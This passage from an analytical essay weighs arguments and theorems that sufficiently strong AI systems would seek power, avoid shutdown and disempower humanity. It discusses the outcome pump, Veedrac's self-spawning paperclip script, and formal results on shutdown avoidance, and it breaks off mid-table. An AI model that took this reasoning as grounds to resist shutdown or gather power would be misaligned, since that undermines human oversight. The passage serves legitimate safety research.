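The calculation so far assumes that a system has nothing to weigh against its goal except the practical costs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents usually have other values too. He notices that Bostrom's thesis contains an inference, from what would help an agent to what the agent will do, and he separates three claims:

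- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps between these claims with money, which is useful for many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent who passes up a chance to get money. Pursuing something also doesn't imply pursuing it without limit. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but very few people who want a salary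 would rob a bank for more, and even fewer seek control over the world. He adds that this is partly because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

An argument for danger therefore works only if systems care very little about what happens to people, or care enough about something else to override that concern. Slight misalignment, as in Thorstad's example of an AI that places a little too much value on humans drinking green tea, is not enough. He also thinks the known failures of training fall far short of what is needed, since many come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That shows the model can recognize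 the problem, but an answer in conversation is weak evidence about what a much stronger system would do when acting on a goal. Thorstad also disputes the theorems that researchers have offered to support the argument.

Defenders can accept all three distinctions and argue that strength helps close the gaps. A system whose target gives people no weight has no scruples to hold it back, so the comparison with a decent person who won't rob a bank doesn't apply. But Thorstad can fairly ask why anyone should expect engineers to produce such a system. The better reply is about systems that give people some weight. One of the conditions he describes is "rapid swamping", in which an agent could achieve enough of some goal to outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. How much an agent could achieve depends on how capable it is.

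A system might treat the disempowerment of humanity as being as bad as losing a quadrillion paperclips, which at a gram each would weigh a billion tonnes, or roughly half the steel the world makes in a year. While the system runs a single factory, it could never gain that many by acting against people, so it would behave as though no number of paperclips could outweigh human control. If it became able to mine the whole planet, the same values would favour taking over, and tests of the weaker system might have shown nothing wrong. This reply works only if additional paperclips keep adding value at a roughly constant rate. If their total value has a ceiling below the value the system places on human control, or if the system refuses to disempower people whatever it would gain, becoming stronger would not make taking over worthwhile.

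## Whether the danger needs an agent

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it predicts that it could then no longer play chess. Other writers argue that the danger doesn't depend on such predictions, and that selecting hard enough among futures, plans or answers is dangerous even when nothing in the process has goals or takes actions. If they are right, building a powerful system without goals would not be enough to make it safe.

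### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's outcome pump comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). This imaginary device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user assigns each outcome a reset probability, and people only ever experience a history in which no reset took place. The device changes the chances as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

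new chance of an outcome ∝ old chance × (1 − reset probability)

With a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100.

In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and cannot reach his mother inside a burning building. He can't instruct the pump in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him.

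The pump has no plans and no representation of itself, though an observer might think it had defended itself against correction. Its makers wanted to make regret unlikely, but they actually made a press of the button unlikely, and the user's death also prevents that. So a process without a mind can cause the kind of harm that the means branch predicts, although in this case only because the button was part of the target.

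Ruling out explosions doesn't help much, because in Yudkowsky's next version the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality". In a May 2024 note, he emphasized that the example is not about an AI and doesn't imply that a superintelligence would misunderstand human values. His point, as in *Complexity of value*, is how much information a superintelligence's goals would have to contain. *Value is complex and fragile* retells the story and applies it to AI more directly, describing the pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a "super-butler" that does whatever people ask.

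### What would have happened without the pump

A commenter on the post objected that firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out. If the pump only changes the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible, it should usually produce a rescue. To see when this objection works, suppose that, without the pump, the mother has a 1 in 10 chance of rescue and a 1 in a million chance of being thrown out by an explosion, and that the pump always resets if she is still inside.

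| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| All outcomes with her outside count equally | Rescue is 100,000 times as likely as an explosion |
| The explosion throws her further, and the pump favours it by a factor of a million | An explosion is 10 times as likely as rescue |
| All outcomes with her outside count equally, but the chance of rescue was only 1 in a billion | An explosion is 1,000 times as likely as rescue |

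In the first setting, the user asks for something that had about a 10% chance of happening anyway, which takes roughly 3.3 bits of optimization. The pump becomes deadly if it strongly rewards extreme distances, or if the user demands something that was very unlikely to happen safely. In the last row, getting her outside by any route takes about 20 bits. This supports the thesis in one respect, since a wish that is fairly safe under weak selection becomes lethal under strong selection.

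But the danger also depends on the outcomes the pump selects from. With a leaking gas main and no firefighters nearby, even weak selection could kill her. Other commenters pointed out that the relevant probabilities are physical, and may differ greatly from what the user expects. Over a few minutes, the easiest way to meet the device's condition might be for its sensor to fail. One of them wondered whether this undermines the parable, because the problem would then be that the machine draws from a bizarre distribution, rather than the wish itself.

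### Drawing a plan at random

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rob Bensinger argues that the danger of advanced AI lies in plans, rather than in futures. By plans, he means sequences of actions that push the world towards a state that is hard to reach. He considers it a misconception that the danger has to do with agents or self-awareness.

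Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all possible written plans, with probabilities that depend on length. We know only that carrying it out would achieve something beyond present human ability, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He claims that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone, because the project requires knowledge and technology that could also do a lot of damage. He also applies instrumental convergence to the plans themselves, arguing that successful ones will tend to include steps for seizing resources and removing people, who might otherwise build a rival AI.

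Bensinger claims this only for the vast majority of successful plans. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted even that, and saw no reason why lethal plans should dominate once we require only that a plan succeeds. Suppose that, in the weighting by length, each extra bit halves a plan's weight, and that the steps for seizing resources and removing people add 10 bits. Plans with those steps then start with about a thousandth of the weight of plans without them, and would have to be about a thousand times as likely to succeed to make up half of the successful plans. Bensinger gives reasons to think that these steps help, but doesn't estimate how much. They would presumably help more with more ambitious goals, if harmless approaches to those goals nearly always fail.

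Drawing such a plan at random needs no agent, but the plan itself may well describe one. Nobody can write down every step of several years of brain research in advance, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A short plan that succeeds would probably have to set up something that observes results and decides what to do next.

The thought experiment is relevant to engineering only if AI systems resemble random plans. Bensinger argues that AI systems are more like random plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a good approximation. He thinks people feel safe around plans because the plans they know are weak or come from people with ordinary human psychology.

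The AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the comparison. Engineers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which changes a network in small steps to reduce its errors. Pope said this isn't the same as drawing at random from all the networks that perform well. He later added that any training process can be described as weighted random sampling, so anyone making the argument has to specify the sampling weights and explain how they differ from those of human learning. He also thought that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like tendencies. One reply restated Bensinger's argument, without the random draw, as the claim that human plans have special features that come from human biology and culture, and that the plans of large networks will lack them. This claim is easier to defend, but it depends on the networks people actually train, so a fact about the space of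 all plans can't establish it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Bensinger's framing. Ngo said that agents that try to achieve goals were "the core thing" he worried about, and Bensinger had called this a misconception. A commenter defended Bensinger, arguing that instrumental convergence is a property of problems, not of agents. The argument has some merit, since money helps to build a bridge whether or not anyone wants the bridge. But a plan does harm only if someone or something carries it out, and Bensinger's own version includes a button that executes the plan.

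### A text predictor and a request for paperclips

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), Veedrac tells a story about what might press such a button. The owner of a powerful language model has made sure it is not an agent. It predicts text, has no memory between queries and wants nothing. Each time it runs, it can do only as much coherent thinking as a person does in about ten seconds. It has no notion of itself as a particular machine.

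A language model's owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and its answer is to buy them online. Asked for a better way, the model writes a short program that queries the same model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back. Writing this program requires only the information that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful answer might use that ability, so the model doesn't need a hidden motive.

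In the story the owner reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the owner had run it. The program might have crashed, or sent out thousands of emails and placed a dozen orders. Or one of the queries might have returned a new version of the program to fix the poor coordination between the different attempts. Further versions would then spread across the local computers, and one of them would start keeping a database of results and shut down the less organized ones. Eventually the process would be optimizing hard for paperclips, with the original model unchanged at its centre.

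Veedrac locates the danger in the model's ability to find very good answers, which is the "optimality" of the title. The program that acts on those answers can be crude. Veedrac acknowledges that even the first version is an agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, but that routine contains hardly any of the intelligence. On this view, removing every trace of agency from a model leaves the danger in place, because a few lines of code can put the agency back.

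That is a good argument against relying on the absence of goals in a model. It doesn't show that the danger needs no agent, because in the story nothing bad happens until the owner starts a program that pursues a goal. Veedrac also imagines a model that helps its owner invent self-replicating factories, which the wrong string of instructions could turn against everyone. Another model improves computers until someone else builds a deadly AI. In these cases other people, or another AI, take the actions that the model doesn't. Much of the story is also assumption. A swarm of hastily written scripts might keep failing, and the story works only if the model gives answers far better than any its training rewarded.

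Near the end, Veedrac concedes that "without the agent it is easier to abstain from optimizing the wrong things." In the story, the owner could decline to run the program because nothing was working to change his mind. An agent that wanted the program to run might have disguised it or found another way to start it. How much protection this gives depends on whether a person reads each output. Many products now run a language model's commands automatically in a loop, which removes the pause that saved the owner.

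### Whether strength and agency can be separated

One critic in the comments said that agency and optimization power are clearly not independent, on any reasonable definition of either. He objected to the idea that a system could finish a complete plan before needing any agency to carry it out. In practice, carrying out a plan requires thinking along the way. If the paperclip supplier's website is down, somebody has to notice and try another supplier. A system that does well on long tasks therefore has to observe and adjust, and those abilities are a large part of what makes something an agent.

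Veedrac answered that the model in the story does produce its steps one at a time, in response to what has happened so far, but that producing a good next step is a different ability from carrying it out, or from wanting someone to carry it out. Both sides can be right. A model could in principle propose steps and leave a person to decide whether to carry them out, but anyone who wants results quickly has a reason to combine the two abilities. A system that can act and see the consequences will also usually get further than one that has to wait for a person to report back.

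*Agents are dangerous* gives further reasons to treat agents as the greater threat. An agent with general-purpose search can optimize anything that its model of the world can represent. If its model can represent its own design, Omohundro's argument about self-improvement applies. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* likewise bases its analysis on a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which agentic systems that seek power cause the catastrophe.

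Two examples suggest that open-ended search may predict danger better than agency does. Grace imagines a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably and would look as if it had a goal. But it would not discover strange new ways of tidying, because it can only take routes that its reflexes already contain, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. The outcome pump has no goals, but it is dangerous because it will take any route to the specified outcome.

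Veedrac came close to this view in replies to readers. Veedrac agreed that a dumpling optimized to weigh exactly one kilogram would be harmless, but said that a baseball optimized far enough for speed would end the world. Veedrac's explanation was that optimal strategies become dangerous when they come from a broad enough domain.

### Evolution

Natural selection optimizes strongly without a mind. As far as it has a target, that target is how many copies genes leave, and harm to other species counts only if it affects that number. It has produced wasps that lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat from the inside. It also produced early photosynthetic bacteria, which filled the air with oxygen that was probably poisonous to much of the life around them. Most species that ever lived are extinct, but changes in climate and other disasters explain many of those losses,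 so the total doesn't show what selection does by itself.

Yudkowsky uses a laboratory result to show how far the results of selection can depart from human expectations. Some early biologists thought that selecting groups for small populations would favour animals that restrained their own breeding. When experimenters tried it, they got cannibalism, especially of immature females. Restraint and cannibalism both keep a population small, but cannibals leave more offspring. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

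Even so, billions of years of selection have not left the Earth to a single species. Selection has no overall target for the living world, and each lineage competes with others that are also adapting. When a predator gets faster, its prey may evolve better defences. Selection also works slowly and can't prepare for a benefit many generations ahead. Premise 1 of the numbered argument usually fails here, because no lineage stays far ahead of the others for long.

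Humans are the obvious exception. People have exterminated many species, often without meaning to, by clearing land for farms or bringing in rats and cats. As Veedrac notes, human societies change much too fast for evolution to control them. Evolution therefore supports both sides of the dispute. It has caused enormous harm without a mind, but the fastest destruction by any single species came after evolution had produced agents who could plan.

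Grace warns against attributing human dominance to intelligence alone. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule over them. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most human power comes from knowledge that people share and build up over generations. This is a problem for the claim that one clever machine would quickly overpower everyone. It is less of a problem for a thesis about optimization, because a society that accumulates knowledge can steer the world much more strongly than any of its members can.

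### Companies

Companies also pursue goals with abilities that no single person has. Grace uses them to test the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI. She takes her outline of that argument and replaces "superhuman AI systems" with "corporations", which gives roughly the following:

1. Pursuing goals is economically valuable, so any given company is likely to be goal-directed.
2. A company's goals are likely to be disastrous if it fully achieves them. Useful goals that are also safe are hard to find, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goal they intend.
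3. Companies with bad goals could take control of the future, either suddenly through new technology or gradually by accumulating wealth, since a company has far more intelligence than a person.
4. The future is therefore likely to be very bad.

Grace agrees that this describes real problems with companies. But if the reasoning is at least as sound for companies as for AI, it proves too much, because it also implies that companies will end humanity, which people don't generally expect.

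One reply is that companies consist of people, who can restrain them. Employees can refuse an order or report it to the police, and a plan that killed everyone would kill the staff and shareholders too. Grace also mentions the replies that companies are not smart enough or not coherent enough to be so dangerous. She doesn't reject any of these replies, but answers that anyone making the original argument must then state the relevant differences and show that AI systems lack whatever restrains companies.

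Premise 1 in the numbered version of the thesis provides part of the answer, because it requires a process that steers more strongly than humans can correct. Companies usually don't meet that condition, because governments can fine them or break them up. But this answer narrows the thesis, since it implies that very strong optimization can be tolerable as long as something stronger can correct it.

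The people inside a company are an imperfect safeguard. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own scientists knew of the link to cancer, and employees who would never have poisoned a neighbour helped. Human staff seem to protect better against sudden, obvious atrocities than against gradual harm spread over many customers.

Veedrac draws a more pessimistic lesson from companies and countries. Hardly anyone wants human extinction, yet ordinary research in physics and biology has brought humanity close to having several ways to cause it. The discovery of DNA, for example, was not part of a long-term terrorist plan. This supports the claim that progress towards harmless aims creates dangerous abilities. Nuclear weapons are a poor example, however, because governments built them on purpose. Any of these weapons also still requires somebody to decide to use it or fail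 to contain it.

Grace's comparison becomes less reassuring as companies automate. A firm that handed most of its decisions and work to AI systems would have fewer employees who could refuse an order, and fewer whose survival depended on the result. Its owners and regulators might still be able to stop it, but they would have to notice the harm from outside.

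## Theorems about seeking power

Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, such as the robot that can't play chess once someone has switched it off. Several researchers have since tried to prove that survival and power help achieve most goals, using models that define "most" exactly. Their theorems concern agents and bear on premise 6 of the numbered argument, that resources and freedom from interference help to reach high-ranking outcomes.

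### Markov decision processes and power

The best-known theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states and chooses from a finite number of actions. The current state and the chosen action alone determine the probability of moving to each possible next state. Each state carries a reward, a number the agent collects on every visit. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much discounted reward as any other.

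Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fixed the states and moves but left the rewards open. They asked what optimal policies have in common across reward functions, the different ways of giving every state a reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value starting from s − reward of s)

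The formula subtracts the reward of s because an agent already in s can't influence that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state collects that state's reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the one with the larger reward, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

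These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If we knew that an agent valued only being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore state their main results as counts.

### What "most" means

Each way of assigning a reward function's rewards to the states is called a relabelling. Three states with rewards of 5, 2 and 0, for example, have six relabellings. A beats B for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, A beats B in at least as many relabellings as B beats A. Each relabelling counts equally, however likely engineers are to produce it.

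State s offers at least as many options as state t if every course of events possible from t is also possible from s once we swap the names of some states. Turner and colleagues prove that s then has at least as much power as t for most reward functions, at any discount rate. They also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal. If going right leads to a region with at least as many options as going left does, and the agent has no other way into either region, then going right is optimal at least as often.

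The proofs rely on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left better, swapping the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

### Why shutdown is best for one goal in ten

In a simple example, an agent chooses once among ten end states and then stays where it is. It is shut down in one of them and still running in the other nine. Of all the ways to assign ten different rewards to these states, one in ten gives shutdown the highest reward, so staying on is best for nine goals in ten.

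Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular state that the agent could stay in forever, as long as it has alternatives. A robot may pause in the middle of a room and then move on, but it can't move on from being shut down, so it tends to avoid shutdown. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, a ghost's touch leads to a "game over" screen that never changes. A living player can still reach thousands of other situations, so not dying immediately is better under most reward functions, most of which look nothing like the game's own scoring.

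The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, but going north-east is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. Turner and colleagues call seeking power a "detour" in such cases. Similarly, a traveller who probably wants to visit one of two nearby towns has little reason to go first to a distant junction with roads to three towns.

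### The Dreamland objection

The shutdown result depends on the number of alternatives, and Thorstad shows that this number is easy to change. He adds Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If we add ninety Dreamland states to the ten end states, the same reasoning implies that 90% of goals favour Dreamland.

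| How we count | Shutdown is best | Dreamland is best | One of the other nine is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Dreamland | 10% | – | 90% |
| Ninety separate Dreamland states | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| All of Dreamland as one state | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by telling their systems about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them about equally. The second reply is more plausible, but it abandons the argument that shutdown is unattractive because it is only one state, since it allows a huge network of states to be worth no more than one.

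Defenders can answer that the nine running states differ in ways that matter to a system's goals. One might contain many paperclips and another many digits of pi, while the states in Dreamland differ only in their number of imaginary sheep. This seems right for goals about the outside world. It would also explain why Dreamland is a poor safety measure, since a system with the goal of making paperclips would ignore it however large it was. But the defence now depends on which differences matter to a system's goals, which the theorem doesn't specify. The counting argument about human survival had the same weakness, because its conclusion depended on how one counted outcomes.

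### From avoiding shutdown to harming people

Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of proving the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown helps answer the objection that we could simply switch such an agent off, but it doesn't show that the agent would be dangerous in the first place. Power in the theorem's sense is also compatible with any aim, so an agent might seek it in order to save the whales.

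This objection is weaker against the means branch of the thesis, which already includes acting to prevent interference. But avoiding shutdown doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. They acknowledge they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

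It doesn't always do so. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings but are so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion. Each can bring about any order with certainty, so each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) deals with resources directly. As Tarsney describes it, the agent decides how to divide its resources among the separate regions that make up its world. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used at one step produce new ones at the next. This brings the mathematics closer to Omohundro's drive to acquire resources, but the conclusions depend on those rules.

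### Whether relabelled goals predict behaviour

Finally, Thorstad objects that relabellings tell us little about any actual agent. In his example, he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100, and swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who would rob her. But his upbringing and moral learning had a lot to do with why he lacks those values, so it isn't just luck. If blackmail and murder are also possible, helping comes out best in only six of the 24 ways to assign the four values, yet the extra options don't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

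Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power if we have no other information, and they accept that we do have some, because designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage the bad kinds of power-seeking. The theorem doesn't prove this, though it may be true.

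Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap by bringing in training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's behaviour was optimal in the states it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end of the level. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

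Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or stay on. Suppose that its goal favours shutting down. They swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent could keep returning to. Before the swap, the agent could collect the larger reward only once, by shutting down, but now it can collect that reward repeatedly by staying on. The swap doesn't change the rewards for states seen in training, so the new goal fits the training data equally well. If there are n states the agent can return to often enough, each goal that favours shutdown can be turned into n different goals that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training therefore favour staying on, which is 90% when n is nine.

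This improves on counting all goals because it allows for good behaviour in training. But the 90% is a prediction about a trained agent only if every compatible goal is equally likely, and Thorstad's objection applies to that assumption too. A system that has learned to value something in familiar states will probably value it in similar new ones. The theorem also requires that the agent can't get back to any training state from the new situation, and that shutdown never occurred in training. Developers could make the second condition false by switching the system off during training and rewarding it for cooperating. Finally, the theorem requires that no state has a negative reward. If the agent received a negative reward at every step while running, it could earn more reward overall by shutting down.

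Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, later raised a more basic doubt. Krakovna and Kramar credit his post *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) for the point that a trained agent may not learn to optimize its training reward. Developers use rewards to adjust a system's behaviour, and the resulting system might follow a collection of habits instead of aiming at reward. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function would then be little help in predicting what that system does. Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but they still assume that the agent learns some goal and pursues it optimally.

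### What random desires favour

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked which choices are rational for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent is more likely to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

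The bias against chance shows how modest these effects can be. Suppose an agent has three options. Two lead to certain outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the values the agent places on the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, it will prefer the coin toss about 30% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time. The coin toss is best less often because the average of two random values tends to lie closer to the middle than a single value does.

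These biases can also favor different choices, and Gallow told one critic that he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular decision. He suggested that critics should object to his probability distribution over desires, and challenged them to propose another.

Comparing groups of plans can show a strong tendency to gather resources even when comparing single plans shows none. Suppose an agent has ten plans, nine of which begin by gathering resources. If all ten have equally random values, any two plans are equally likely to beat each other, but the best plan starts with gathering resources nine times out of ten. As in Dreamland, though, the tendency comes from the number of plans on each side, and somebody could reverse it by describing the tenth plan as a hundred slightly different ones.

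Even the bias towards keeping options open may not threaten people. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's negative results, like the claims he criticizes, concern random desires. Future systems will have particular goals, constrained by designers' intentions, training and technical limits.

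### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney asks what is true in the idea of instrumental convergence while assuming less than Turner and colleagues. His agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximize expected utility. They can value the final outcomes in any way, so their goals need not be sums of rewards collected over time. He calls an agent "random" if nothing in the process that produced its goals favours one outcome over another or rules out any pattern of values. He excludes agents indifferent between all outcomes.

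He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. A kind of advantage is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the option with less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. He makes "wider" precise in four ways:

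| Notion of power | Set A gives more power than set B if | Highest grade it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A contains every lottery in B and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | B lies wholly inside A, touching none of its edges | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A contains B and more, once we relabel the outcomes in B | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B lies wholly inside A, once we relabel the outcomes in B | Strict |

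Suppose one option lets an agent choose between tea and coffee, and another lets it choose between tea, coffee and juice. An agent that likes juice best will take the larger menu. Any other agent can get its favourite drink from either menu, so suppose it tosses a coin. If each drink is equally likely to be the favourite, two thirds of random agents choose the larger menu. So when one menu includes the other, there is strict convergence but not absolute convergence.

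Interiority requires that an agent's options improve in every direction. For example, an agent might be able to raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. With more money or computing power, it could raise that probability to 80%, leaving 10% each. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes does better with the extra resources.

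Such an agent will also take risks to get the resources, and its goals determine how much risk it will accept. If it values only one of the three outcomes, it should accept up to a 25% chance of ending up with something worthless. If it likes two of the outcomes equally and dislikes only the third, it should accept no more than about 11%.

Tarsney also uses these results to partly support older claims about survival and information. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so only one lottery remains open to it. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving gives it at least as much power. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. These results hold in idealized cases, though, and Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others.

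### Options that power cannot rank

When options involve such trade-offs, there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power, or by anything else, can predict the choices of random agents even in the weak sense. His proof compares the power to prevent an outcome with the power to promote one.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a probability of 25%.

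An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, because it is then certain to be satisfied. Promoting a good outcome would still leave about an 8% chance of the disaster. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers to promote that outcome, because ruling out a different one would leave only an 11% chance of getting what it wants. The option that most random agents choose therefore depends on whether they tend to be easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's definition of a random agent does not specify.

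This matters for the thesis because real decisions about power often look like this one. A system could accept close supervision in exchange for more computing power, or keep its independence and remain small. Someone who doesn't know its goals can't assume that only one of these choices counts as seeking power.

### Near-absolute power

The rankings become more useful when an agent has a chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goals, no position has a higher expected utility than absolute power. Tarsney adds that the value of a position changes smoothly with the lotteries it offers, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects most agents that maximize expected utility to be tempted by it, unless the costs are very high or their prospects without it are already very good.

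Of these results, this one gives the most support to the words "sufficiently strong" in the thesis. A weak system surrounded by rivals has no realistic way to gain absolute power, so it faces ordinary trade-offs, and what it does depends on its goals. As a system becomes much stronger than everyone else, one of its options may become better than the others for almost any goal. But greater strength can also improve how well the system would do without absolute power, which leaves it less to gain by taking over.

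Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough to worry about, though he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. He also allows that an agent might object to seeking power in itself, which rules out absolute convergence because no option is then certain to attract every agent. He thinks weaker grades of convergence probably still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. Engineers may know more, since they can train systems to avoid seeking power.

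### What the theorems assume

All these results concern agents that choose perfectly by their own standards. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents usually see only part of their situation. They say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

Assuming that agents choose perfectly also makes some positions look more powerful than they are. It would be odd to say that a reader has the power to win the lottery because they could in principle pick the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a version of their measure that counts only the policies an agent can actually find. In their example, turning left leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. Turning right leads to one easy outcome and two others, each of which requires one exact action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With evenly spread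 random rewards, left is worth 2/3 and right 1/2 to an agent that can't find the hidden actions, but right is worth 3/4 to a perfect agent. So the position that gives an agent the most power can change as the agent gets stronger, and behaviour observed in a weaker agent may not continue.

The theorems also assume some symmetry between goals. Turner and colleagues count relabellings of a goal equally, Krakovna and Kramar count all goals compatible with training equally, and Tarsney's random agents favour no outcome in advance. The results are therefore relevant to the reading of the thesis on which almost all targets are dangerous, but much less informative about the useful targets that engineers can specify. Krakovna and Kramar come closest to addressing useful targets, but only by assuming that training leaves an agent's goals in new situations to chance.

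The results also depend on the environment. Turner and colleagues require one region to contain an exact copy of another's options, and note that irregular randomness can break the match. The agent also needs an action that keeps it running. Turner and colleagues expect agents that maximize average reward to stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible." If none of an agent's actions affect the off switch, even its optimal policy can't avoid shutdown.

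## Theorems about optimizing an imperfect objective

The theorems about power assume little about an agent's goals, but engineers pick an objective because it resembles what they want. Several researchers have tried to prove what happens when a strong optimizer pursues an objective that is incomplete or slightly wrong. Their results bear on premise 4, that the highest-ranking outcomes lack what humans need. They apply mostly to the reading of the thesis that covers useful targets people can specify.

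### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's worry about variables missing from an objective into a theorem. The paper's model describes the world as a list of attributes, all of which people value. A human gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot then gradually changes the world, within a resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

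Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. They leave out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement, and well-being, which is much harder. If no attribute can fall below zero, one possible course of events looks like this:

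| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
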